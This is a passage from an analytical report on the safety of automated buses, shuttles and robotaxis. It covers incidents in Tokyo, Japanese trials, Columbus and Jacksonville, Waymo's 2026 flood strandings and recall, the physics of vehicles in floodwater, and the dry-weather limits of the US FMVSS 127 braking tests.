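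The investigation also could not establish whether the emergency stop would have prevented the contact. Toyota did not supply figures for the delay and build-up of braking after each switch is pressed, saying that they vary with the road and the vehicle. When the operator did press the button, it cut the power before the vehicle had saved its detailed sensor data, so the record of what the sensors detected around the athlete was lost.

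Although the surviving record is limited, the log also corrects two early statements. Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, first gave the speed as one or two km/h, according to The Drive. Toyota (2021) listed the operator's emergency braking among the actions that came before the vehicle stopped, but the log shows it 0.85 s after the stop.

Toyota restarted the service on 31 August. Operators now controlled acceleration, braking and stopping by hand, the warning sound was louder, and each vehicle had more crew. The organisers raised the number of guides at junctions from six to more than 20 and assigned some to vehicles and others to pedestrians. Toyoda told reporters that the accident showed automated vehicles were "not yet realistic for normal roads", according to Carsales. For the longer term, the committee recommended signals that separate pedestrians from vehicles, roadside sensors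 that can warn a vehicle about people it cannot yet detect, and better protection for recorded data.

### Handovers between people and machines

Coordination has also failed between attendants and automated vehicles in other Japanese trials. MLIT counted one incident related to automated driving in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, and noted that these are only the ones it knows about. It presents them as reconstructed examples and doesn't name the places.

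In one incident, a driver steered by hand around a parked vehicle and then tried to switch back to automatic, but the conditions for switching were not met and the vehicle stayed in manual mode. The driver did not notice, did not steer, and hit a roadside structure. In another, an operator whose vehicle was getting too close to a bus stop pressed the ordinary stop button instead of the emergency one, and the vehicle struck the kerb. In a third, a driver took over the steering to pass a stopped vehicle, but the system still controlled the throttle. When the road ahead cleared, the vehicle accelerated so sharply on a slope that a passenger fell and was injured.

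An attendant also has little time to correct a sudden fault. On 29 August 2025, a bus on trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, was driving itself at about 20 km/h under a driver's supervision (Level 2), with 12 passengers and three crew aboard. It swerved left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h, slightly injuring three people. The software had steered towards an out-of-date target position because of a defect present since development, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), and the collision avoidance did not act. On a busy pavement, the bus could have hit pedestrians.

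Automated braking can lead to a collision even when it works correctly. In another of the ministry's examples, a vehicle turning left detected a pedestrian and stopped in the junction, and a city bus trying to overtake ran into the back of it. The bus driver apparently did not expect an automated vehicle to stop there.

### A sudden stop in Columbus

The Linden LEAP began running two shuttles from the French company EasyMile in a residential district of Columbus in February 2020. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, one of them pulled away from a stop on 20 February with two passengers and a safety operator on board. At 7.1 mph it braked abruptly, though no pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle had caused it to stop. One passenger was hurt when she slid from her seat to the floor, and she sought medical attention.

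EasyMile first explained that the shuttle had made an emergency stop "as it is programmed to do for safety", according to Insurance Journal (2020). The company's review traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, similar to a steering wheel slipping in a driver's hands. The shuttle continuously checked its condition against a set of rules, which EasyMile called the safety chain, and stopped whenever one was broken. *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), the account by the city programme Smart Columbus, lists insects, exhaust from other vehicles, the distribution of weight on board and the state of the road as other possible causes of a sudden stop.

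The passenger fell from the seat even though the shuttle was travelling at only 7.1 mph, a speed at which hitting a pedestrian would usually do limited harm. A vehicle takes about 1.1 s to stop from that speed at 0.3 g and about half a second at 0.6 g. Smart Columbus reported the speed but not the deceleration, so the incident does not show how hard a shuttle can safely brake with seated passengers.

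On 25 February NHTSA barred EasyMile's 16 shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers. The conditions for their return included seat belts, an audible reminder that the vehicle could stop suddenly, more signs, a second manual remote for the operator, and closer checks on operators' performance. EasyMile also relaxed some safety chain rules, within its safety limits, to make sudden stops rarer. This prevents some needless stops, but the shuttle will also keep driving through some deviations that previously halted it.

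Smart Columbus (2020) concluded its review in May 2020 by acknowledging that these changes would reduce sudden stops but "not entirely prevent" them. EasyMile maintained that the shuttle had made the safest response and that subways and trams brake more abruptly (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). That comparison offers little reassurance to passengers who do not know a stop is coming. Seat belts solve this problem on a small shuttle where everyone sits, but they do not help people standing in a city bus. A crowded street would also lead to more stops, since every person near the vehicle's path could trigger one.

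### People hidden by other vehicles

Occlusion, where something blocks the view of a person, caused none of these three incidents, but it is the hardest problem a transit vehicle faces at stops because better sensors on the vehicle cannot solve it. A bus standing at its stop hides anyone walking around its front.

Suppose a shuttle passes such a bus. Let g be the sideways gap between the place where a person comes into view and the edge of the shuttle's path, and w the person's speed, so that the person needs a time T = g/w to reach the path. The dangerous case is the one in which a shuttle at constant speed v would arrive at that same moment. It is then v·T away, and it can stop in time only if v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·T, where t is the delay and a the deceleration. This simplifies to

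v ≤ 2a(T − t)

With the usual 0.5 s delay and braking at 0.3 g, the highest safe speeds are:

| Sideways gap | Person walking at 5 km/h | Cyclist at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 km/h | None |
| 2 m | 20 km/h | None |
| 3 m | 35 km/h | 5 km/h |

"None" means that the cyclist reaches the shuttle's path before its brakes take hold. Slowing down would not prevent a collision in these cases, but it would reduce the force of the impact. A delay of 0.2 s would raise the safe speed for a walker with a 1 m gap from 5 to 11 km/h but would barely help a cyclist at that distance. The formula also leaves out people whom the shuttle would pass first. They can still walk into its side, as the athlete did in Tokyo.

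Where the street is wide enough, moving the shuttle's path a metre away from stationary vehicles therefore helps more than most brake improvements. Roadside sensors can also help because they detect a person before the vehicle has a clear view. The Tokyo committee recommended them for junctions with poor visibility.

Hasegawa, Shinyashiki and colleagues found a similar divide in *自動運転車導入による生活道路交差点部周辺の出合い頭事故削減可能性の評価*, a modelling study of blind junctions in a residential part of Akita in northern Japan. Replacing conventional vehicles with automated ones cut modelled collisions with pedestrians by 98.5% but those with cyclists by only 25.7%. Collisions that could not have been avoided at any low speed fell by 93.3% for pedestrians and 66.7% for cyclists. The model assumes that the vehicle recognises a cyclist as soon as one appears, but the Eiheiji cart failed to recognise a stationary bicycle.

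### Jacksonville's first year

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority in Florida launched NAVI (Neighborhood Autonomous Vehicle Innovation) on 30 June 2025. Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) describes it as the first permanent automated public transport system in the United States to run in regular revenue service. According to the authority, NAVI carried more than 15,200 passengers and covered more than 61,000 miles in automated mode in its first year, without a safety incident caused by the automated driving system.

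That is a better record than those of the trials in Eiheiji and Columbus, though 61,000 miles is far too little to show that serious collisions are rare. The vehicles drove about four miles for each passenger and carried some 42 passengers a day, so they cannot have met many large groups of their own passengers at stops, where a busy bus route is hardest to automate. The total mileage also does not show how much of the driving was in rain.

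The words "caused by the automated driving system" narrow the claim further. In Tokyo the committee put the operator's late judgement first among the causes, so a count of such collisions might leave that one out. The Japanese ministry classed a collision in which a city bus hit an automated vehicle that had stopped for a pedestrian as unrelated to automation, although the vehicle's unexpected stop was part of what happened. A more useful record for judging how a service copes with crowds would list every contact, passenger fall and emergency stop, regardless of fault, with the weather and the number of people nearby.

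## Robotaxis on flooded roads in 2026

This section covers robotaxis, the driverless cars that people hail with an app, because there is little public evidence on how driverless buses and shuttles cope with floods. Much more is available on these cars, and most of it concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars got stuck in floodwater in several cities in 2026, and the company had to describe one of these events to federal regulators. Its cars carry a few seated passengers and are often empty, and it can take them off the road when a storm approaches, whereas a transit vehicle carries more people, weighs far more and has a timetable to keep.

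### From San Antonio to San Francisco

Flooding had disrupted Waymo's service before 2026. Cars with passengers aboard got stuck in Phoenix during a September storm, and Waymo paused service there for three days, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. No one was injured. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company paused service in that city on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning.

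Waymo began carrying riders in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In early April, one of its empty cars became stranded there in high water. On the night of 20 April, a second empty car entered a flooded road, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. Retrieving it took most of a day. Waymo stopped carrying riders in the city but kept testing cars on its roads with trained staff aboard. On 24 April, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

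On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. A weather station in the Old Fourth Ward measured 4.27 inches of rain (108 mm) in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). The average of 54 mm/h was higher than the heavier of the two rates on the Virginia test track. One empty Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water up to its headlights. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that only one car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were temporarily held up.

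By the next day Waymo had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio was still closed, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists Nashville as the sixth city. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta after cars got stuck there, but it stopped service in Austin, Dallas and Houston because of the forecast, according to the Associated Press's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

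The next large flood was in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November. Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m. By then, one of its cars had blocked a flooded junction on Oak Street and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five cars were stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Service resumed the next day. Waymo paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the storm arrived.

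### A car that detected the water and kept going

The best evidence on why the San Antonio car failed is the form Waymo filed for the recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to the report, the defect is that a Waymo car on a higher speed road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. On 20 April, the San Antonio car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and went on at reduced speed.

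This suggests the fault was in the software's decision, since the sensors had given it a reason to stop. The Washington State lidar system failed similarly when it tracked a pedestrian but gave no warning. Better sensors alone might not have saved the San Antonio car, because it responded to a possibly impassable lane by entering it more slowly. Slowing down is appropriate for a puddle, but in water deep enough to lift the car, it mainly means the car is moving more slowly when the driver, human or not, loses control.

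Waymo gave no reason for that choice on the form and left the box for the cause blank. The software may have assigned a low probability to the lane being impassable. It may also have rated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger, because a car that stops in a 40 mph lane at night can be hit from behind. Either would explain why the defect is limited to higher speed roads, though the form does not define "higher speed".

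Late detection could also have contributed. The form does not give the water's depth, how far away the car detected it or how fast the car entered it. With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 0.4 g on a wet road, a car needs about 50 m to stop from 40 mph. If it detected the water only 30 m ahead, it would still enter at about 28 mph and would be recorded as having slowed but not stopped. Waymo's wording describes how the car responds to a detection, so it fits a poor decision better than late detection.

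Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. Human drivers misjudge floods individually, but a fleet running the same software will make the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur. Shared software also makes repairs quick. On the day of the accident, Waymo updated every affected car to restrict where and when it could drive. A transit agency that buys its vehicles would have to wait for the manufacturer to make such a change.

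### Judging depth from the surface

A vehicle that reliably detects water must still estimate its depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. A camera 2 m above the road views water 30 m ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees. At that angle, still water reflects about two-thirds of the light that hits it, so the camera records mostly reflections of sky, buildings and headlights. Floodwater is also usually muddy, which hides the road even from directly above. Lidar pulses tend to glance off smooth water away from the car, leaving a hole in the point cloud. Water a centimetre deep can produce the same hole as water a metre deep.

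Researchers have therefore looked for indirect ways to estimate depth. One is to train image software to find objects of known size, such as car wheels, kerbs or road signs, and work out how much of each is under water. This works well on close-up photographs, but at 50 m a 10 cm difference in depth covers less than four pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view. The method also fails if no object of known size is standing in the water, as on an empty road at night.

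A second method estimates the water's depth from a map of the road's height. Water lies almost level, so once the vehicle finds the edge of the flood, the depth at any point beyond it is how far the road has dropped since the edge. On a road that slopes down at 4%, the water is about 40 cm deep 10 m past its edge, and an error of 1 m in locating the edge changes the estimate by only 4 cm. This method suits companies that already keep detailed maps, and it would suit a bus on a fixed route even better. But it assumes that the road surface still matches the map, and floods can wash roads away. AccuWeather also warns of stalled vehicles and fast currents under water that looks shallow.

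Fixed gauges measure the water level at a known low spot and send it to drivers or a control room. They are accurate but cover only the places where a city has installed them. A car can also detect slippery conditions through its own wheels. Waymo (2025) describes software that reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction, and that learns from how other road users behave. Waymo calls each car a mobile weather station that shares what it finds with the rest of the fleet. However, the wheels can measure a flooded road only after the car is in the water, so one car has to enter the flood before the others can be warned.

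The behaviour of other traffic is probably the easiest clue to where a flooded road is passable. Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, rode in a Waymo during the storm of 20 May and got stuck three times. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and got out by itself. The third time, on a flooded road beneath a bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it again.

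The second of these stops differs from the San Antonio accident. A car that enters water at normal speed may not have detected it, or may have classified it as harmless. The recall describes only cars that detect a dangerous lane and slow down, so changing how the software responds to that detection would not help a car that had not recognized the danger.

### How deep is too deep

Water lifts a vehicle before it floats it, and the tyres lose grip as the weight on them falls. If the vehicle is treated as a sealed box, the weight left on the tyres, expressed as a mass, is

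m − ρ·A·(d − c)

where m is the vehicle's mass, ρ the density of water (1,000 kg per cubic metre), A the area of its underside, d the depth of the water and c the height of the underside above the road. The formula applies once the water is deeper than c. The vehicle floats when the result reaches zero.

The table uses round figures for an electric crossover about the size of those Waymo runs (2,200 kg, 7.5 m² and an underside 17 cm above the road) and an empty 40-foot city bus (12,700 kg, 27 m² and 28 cm).

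| Depth of water | Weight left on the car's tyres | Weight left on the bus's tyres |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 90% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 56% | 96% |
| 40 cm | 22% | 74% |
| 50 cm | None | 53% |
| 60 cm | None | 32% |

In this model the car floats in about 46 cm of water and the bus in about 75 cm. Real vehicles leak, so they stay on the road in somewhat deeper water. Forty passengers would add about 3 tonnes to the bus and raise its floating depth to about 86 cm. In 40 cm of water, the car's tyres can deliver less than a quarter of their usual braking and steering force.

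A current makes this worse because it pushes on the side of the vehicle while the water reduces the weight on the tyres. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a drag coefficient of 1.2, the car in the table would slide sideways in a current of about 3.4 m/s in water 30 cm deep. At 40 cm, a current of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, would be enough. The US National Weather Service (NWS) similarly warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars, and 2 feet (61 cm) can carry away SUVs and trucks.

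In shallow water, the danger is that a tyre cannot push the water aside quickly enough and rides up on it. A rule of thumb from aircraft tyre research puts the speed at which this happens, in mph, at about 10.35 times the square root of the tyre pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). That gives 62 mph for a car tyre at 36 psi and 109 mph for a bus tyre at 110 psi. Worn tyres lift at lower speeds, and the rule fits bus tyres less well than car tyres, but it still suggests that a city bus is much more likely to get into trouble in deep water than on a thin film.

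A combustion engine stalls when water enters its air intake, which sits high up on many buses. Electric vehicles have no intake, but water can still reach their connectors and make them shut down. The water may become too deep for passengers before it stops the vehicle. The floor of a low-floor bus is only about 35 cm above the road, so water would come in through the doors while most of the vehicle's weight was still on its tyres. Because a bus is more stable in water than a car, it could drive further into a flood, and standing passengers would then have to wade out. People already wading outside are also harder to detect, because the water hides their legs and the software was trained mostly on whole bodies.

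### Weather triggers and map exclusions

The recall's interim remedy was meant to keep cars away from water, without changing how the driving software responds to it. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow its operating limits, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Sundeen quoted the company in the San Antonio Report as saying that it was also limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur.

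Restricting when and where the cars drive is a sensible first step. It doesn't require estimating water depth, works even if a car's sensors can't detect water, and can be in place within hours. But it depends on predicting both when and where floods will happen. The recall form describes restrictions "at times and in locations" with an elevated risk, which suggests that both conditions must be met. If weather triggers catch 80% of floods in time, the map includes 80% of the places that flood, and the two are independent, cars would avoid 64% of the floods they would otherwise meet. Restricting cars when either condition is met would raise that to 96%, but it would close every mapped low road to them on dry days and the whole city at every alert.

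In the Atlanta storm a month later, Waymo said, the water rose before the NWS had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. The company treats these alerts as one input among several, but its other triggers were also late, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported that two flash flood warnings covered parts of the San Antonio area on the day of the accident there. A stricter trigger based on official alerts might have kept the San Antonio car off the road, depending on when the warnings took effect, but would not have helped in Atlanta.

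Time is short because water in low spots can rise far faster than rain falls. If an underpass with blocked drains collects runoff from an area 20 times its own, rain falling at 54 mm/h would raise the water by about 1.1 m an hour, reaching 30 cm in 17 minutes. A car that picked up a passenger as the downpour began could meet that depth before the end of the ride. Debris had clogged storm drains across Atlanta.

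Cars already on the road when the service pauses still have to finish their trips or find somewhere to wait. Knudsen's car got stuck the first time because it had pulled over. A pause is only safe if each car can reach ground that will stay dry, so the map has to show safe places to wait as well as hazards.

Rainfall is also a poor trigger because floods depend on drains, tides and pipes as well. Central San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain on 18 November, mostly in the morning, according to Infobae. That was little more than half of what the Atlanta station recorded in two hours. For the pause of 23 November, Waymo cited the forecast of exceptionally high tides as well as rain, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The Atlanta newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather trigger could predict,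 but Waymo did not answer that question.

### No sign of a final remedy

Waymo wrote in its filing that it was developing a final remedy to replace the interim one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the final remedy as not supplied and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No amended report appears to have been made public by early December 2026, although Waymo may have filed one. After the Atlanta storm, NHTSA said it was in touch with the company and prepared to act if necessary, according to Quartz (2026).

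Waymo finished another recall much faster. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, and the company decided on a recall on 8 June. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The amended form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and lower speeds when the car may be inside one. Cones and closure signs are in plain view, which may partly explain why this recall was faster.

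A completed remedy is weak evidence that the problem is solved. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in every state. Any final flood remedy will need testing in real floods or similar conditions. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Bloomberg that Waymo needs data from such conditions, probably through a lot of supervised or manual driving. The pauses keep cars safe but also prevent them from collecting that data.

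### Stopping in the wrong place

In San Francisco, some cars made the opposite error to the one in the recall by stopping in traffic. Water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street, and a Waymo stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few lanes still usable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another that stopped in the middle of a flooded crossing, so that drivers had to go round it. At Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, remote staff needed half an hour to move a car with a passenger in it to the right-hand lane.

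It is not known whether Waymo made its software more cautious after the May recall or whether these cars encountered different flood conditions. Either way, the trade-off is the same as that between needless stops and missed pedestrians. Software that stops for any water of uncertain depth will block passable roads in every storm, but letting it drive through whenever the lane is probably passable will occasionally lose a car to deep water.

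Stopping for a flood is also less safe than stopping for a pedestrian. A vehicle that brakes for a person can wait until the person has crossed, but one that stops at the edge of rising water may be standing in it ten minutes later, and may block a fire engine. It needs to stop early enough to turn round, and then do so. In Atlanta, remote agents twice had to reverse Knudsen's car. Reversing a 40-foot bus with traffic behind it is much harder, and a remote operator would struggle to do it through wet cameras.

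### What Waymo's crash record shows about floods

Waymo has a strong case that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. Earlier in the year, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gave the company's figure for crashes involving pedestrians. Over 170 million miles, its cars were 13 times safer, or had about 92% fewer such crashes. This mileage is thousands of times larger than that of any driverless shuttle service described so far.

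Nobody was injured in the San Antonio accidents, and reports from Atlanta and San Francisco mention no injuries. Human drivers also misjudged the flooding, and the Atlanta storm left several ordinary vehicles completely submerged. Waymo presents its pauses as a precaution. When it closed its Bay Area service on 23 November, it said that responsible operation includes "knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

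The average cannot show how the cars perform in a flood, however, because so few of their miles are driven in floods. Suppose 0.1% of Waymo's miles were on flooded streets, and its injury crash rate there was ten times the average human rate. If its rate everywhere else was 83% below the human average, its overall rate would still be 82% below it.

When Waymo pauses service in a city for a storm, its cars drive no miles in the worst weather, while human drivers keep crashing in it. Unless the human benchmark excludes those hours, some of Waymo's measured advantage also comes from not driving in them. Pausing benefits anyone who would otherwise have been in the car, but it doesn't make the software drive better in rain or help passengers who have to travel anyway.

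Injury crash counts also leave out most of what went wrong in 2026. The car that ended up in Salado Creek was empty, so it isn't in the injury count, and neither are the cars that blocked Oak Street and Bayshore Boulevard. Zero injuries in a few events is also weak evidence of low risk, partly because several of the cars were empty. After 15 floodwater incidents without an injury, the true chance of an injury per incident could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence.

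A more useful figure would be the number of cars that enter or stop in floodwater per hour of driving in heavy rain. If Waymo had 100 cars on Atlanta's streets on 20 May and six of them entered or stopped in floodwater, that storm affected 6% of its cars there. Waymo has published neither number.

### Bus drivers and the option to pause

Bus drivers follow looser rules than Waymo's and use more judgement. Under the model manual that US states adapt for truck and bus drivers, they should avoid deep puddles and flowing water if possible. Otherwise, they should slow down, choose a low gear and press the brakes lightly while crossing to keep out water and mud, then dry the brakes. The advice doesn't specify a depth in centimetres. It relies on drivers who pass the same kerbs and underpasses several times a day, can judge the water level against a familiar bus stop, and can radio a dispatcher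 to ask for a diversion.

A driverless bus would need each part of that judgement made explicit. This is easier for a bus on a fixed route than for a robotaxi, because the transit agency can survey every low point on the line, install gauges at the worst ones and plan diversions in advance. Waymo has to do the same for whole cities, and its San Antonio service alone covered 60 square miles.

Pausing service in a storm is much harder for a transit agency than for Waymo. Waymo's customers can usually find another ride, and a human Uber driver picked up Knudsen about 20 minutes after she asked for help. Many bus passengers have no other way home, and they most need shelter and a ride during a storm. Smith called a pause the right short-term response but said a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, because everyone else still has to. Buses already have to run in bad weather.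 An agency that replaced its drivers and then paused its vehicles in every heavy storm would still need enough drivers, and enough buses with steering wheels, to run the service on those days.

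## The weather in which US federal braking tests are run

Waymo recalled its cars after the San Antonio flood because US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, even when no rule covers the fault. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), by contrast, set requirements that every new vehicle must meet before sale. No federal standard includes a rain test for automatic emergency braking (AEB), and none in force requires AEB on a full-size transit bus.

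### Self-certification and objective tests

In the US, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets every applicable standard, a practice called self-certification, and no agency approves the vehicle before it goes on sale. NHTSA can later buy the same model, test it and require a recall if it fails. Under UN rules such as Regulation 131, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

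Self-certification works only if the manufacturer and NHTSA get the same result when they test separately. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule that created FMVSS 127, sets out the legal requirements for a standard, which must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Each test procedure therefore specifies the road surface, light, temperature and weather, and a car has to meet the standard only under those conditions. If a car hit the dummy in a test NHTSA ran during a storm, that would not show that the car had failed the standard.

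### FMVSS 127 and its pedestrian tests

FMVSS 127 applies to passenger cars and to other vehicles, buses included, with a maximum loaded weight of 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) or less. That range takes in vans and small shuttles, but a 40-foot city bus weighs nearly three times as much when empty. The text in force is eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. It requires the vehicle to warn the driver and then brake by itself, without touching the vehicle ahead or the pedestrian mannequin. The pedestrian tests are:

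| Pedestrian | Walking speed | Vehicle speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, impact point 25% across the front | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right, impact point 50% | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running from the left, impact point 50% | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child emerging from behind two parked vehicles, impact point 50% | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
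| Adult standing in the road, impact point 25% | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road ahead, impact point 25% | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

NHTSA may pick any speed in each range, so the vehicle has to pass at every speed. London's bus tests use similar scenarios but give points for a slower impact, whereas any contact is a failure under FMVSS 127. London also tests for cyclists, unlike FMVSS 127.

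Outside the test scenarios, the system must be able to brake for a pedestrian at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. Volvo's London system has the same lower limit, so it also doesn't cover the low speeds at which a bus pulls away from a stop.

Two further tests check for needless braking at 80 km/h. In one, the vehicle drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles 4.5 m apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. Neither test involves a pedestrian, so a system could pass both and still brake for people waiting at the kerb. TRL's road trial in London found that people on the kerb were one of the main triggers.

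NHTSA included tests in darkness because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In those tests, the vehicle has to avoid the mannequin with its low beams on and again with its high beams on.

FMVSS 127 does not set a detection range, and a car can pass with a short one because it brakes hard. With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 0.9 g, a car needs about 21 m to stop from 55 km/h (34 mph), the highest speed in the test with a standing adult. A bus that detected the same person at 21 m and braked at 0.3 g after the same delay could stop in time only from about 22 mph or less. If rain cut the range by 40%, as it did for the lidars on the Virginia track, that speed would drop to about 16 mph. A detection system's success on certified cars is therefore weak evidence that it suits a bus.

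### A dry track and clean sensors

The standard's test conditions are a long way from a bus route in a storm:

| Condition | What FMVSS 127 specifies | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | No precipitation, and no fog or smoke that affects visibility | Rain, snow, fog |
| Road surface | Dry and even, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02 | Wet, worn or flooded roads |
| Sensors | Free of debris and obstructions | Drops, spray, grime |
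| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | Dusk, dark storm clouds |
| Darkness | At most 0.2 lux, apart from the vehicle's own lamps | Streets with lighting |
| Surroundings | Nothing within 7.4 m of either side of the path, except what the test requires | Kerbside crowds, bus shelters |
| Load | At most 277 kg of people and equipment | A full vehicle |

Street lamps typically provide a few lux or more, so most city streets at night fall into the gap between 0.2 and 2,000 lux. More light does not always make a pedestrian easier to detect, as the Virginia images of a pedestrian under streetlights showed. London's night tests do use street lighting.

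The dry surface matters most in the test with the hidden child. The parked vehicles stand at least 2.2 m from the centre of the car's path, so a child moving at 5 km/h takes about 1.6 s to walk from their edge to the impact point. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 m in that time. With a 0.5 s delay and the full grip of the test surface, it stops in about 17 m. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it would need about 27 m and would hit the child at roughly 15 mph. A car that meets the standard could therefore hit this child on a wet street even if its sensors and software work perfectly in rain.

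The standard's general duty to brake for an imminent collision also holds only "under the conditions specified" for the tests, so it seems not to apply when it rains.

One provision of FMVSS 127 may still apply in wet weather. The system must continuously detect its own malfunctions, including any loss of performance caused solely by sensor obstructions, and must light a warning lamp for the driver. The BYD Seal gave no such warning in ADAC's rain tests. A car like that could breach the standard if water on a sensor counts as an obstruction. However, the standard does not define "obstruction", and rain in the air between the car and a pedestrian does not obstruct the sensor itself. The standard also has no procedure for testing the warning.

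### Why NHTSA tests in the dry

NHTSA concentrated on clear weather partly because of crash data. In its 2024 rule, it reported that 72% of fatal rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, and 74% of those with injuries, happened in clear conditions. These figures cover only rear-end crashes, so they are of little use for judging the risk to pedestrians. They also don't account for how many miles people drive in each kind of weather. If a tenth of miles were driven in rain and a fifth of crashes happened in rain, the risk per mile would be more than twice as high in rain as in dry weather, even though most crashes would still happen in the dry.

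The legal need for objective tests is probably a stronger reason. Rain changes from minute to minute, and two test tracks on the same day may have different drop sizes, wind and puddles. This variation is a problem for manufacturers because the no-contact rule does not allow for an occasional failed run. A car that avoids the mannequin in 99% of runs has an 18% chance of at least one collision in 20 runs. If rain lowers its success rate to 90%, the chance rises to 88%, so two honest testers could disagree about the same car.

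Engineers can make tests in rain more repeatable by producing the rain on demand, as the towers on the Virginia Smart Roads and ADAC's hall in Roding do. Wetting the road is easier, and federal brake standards already require it. In one test of heavy vehicles with antilock brakes, the driver must stop on a wet curve without leaving a 12-foot lane. A wet-road test of automatic emergency braking would therefore depart less from existing rules than a test in falling rain.

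Practicability is harder to satisfy, because every model on sale must be able to meet a standard. In 2024 NHTSA pointed out that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the mannequin, even at speeds above those the agency then used in its tests, but by late 2026 it had become less confident.

### The proposal to delay FMVSS 127

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the date by which large carmakers must comply with its automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the change to preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Although the title says "Extends", the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a new one. The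 proposal is open for comment for 60 days.

The agency also wants to clarify how far a test speed may differ from its target and to add procedures for checking that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. If those checks include blocking a sensor, they could help enforce the obstruction provision. NHTSA has announced no change to the dry-weather conditions. It is asking for data on whether the rule is practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests it may loosen some requirements.

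In the notice, quoted by Land Line, NHTSA also worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles under the present timetable and so could not legally sell them. Under self-certification, a standard that much of the industry cannot meet stops sales, so NHTSA has to set its requirements near what carmakers can already achieve or give them years to catch up.

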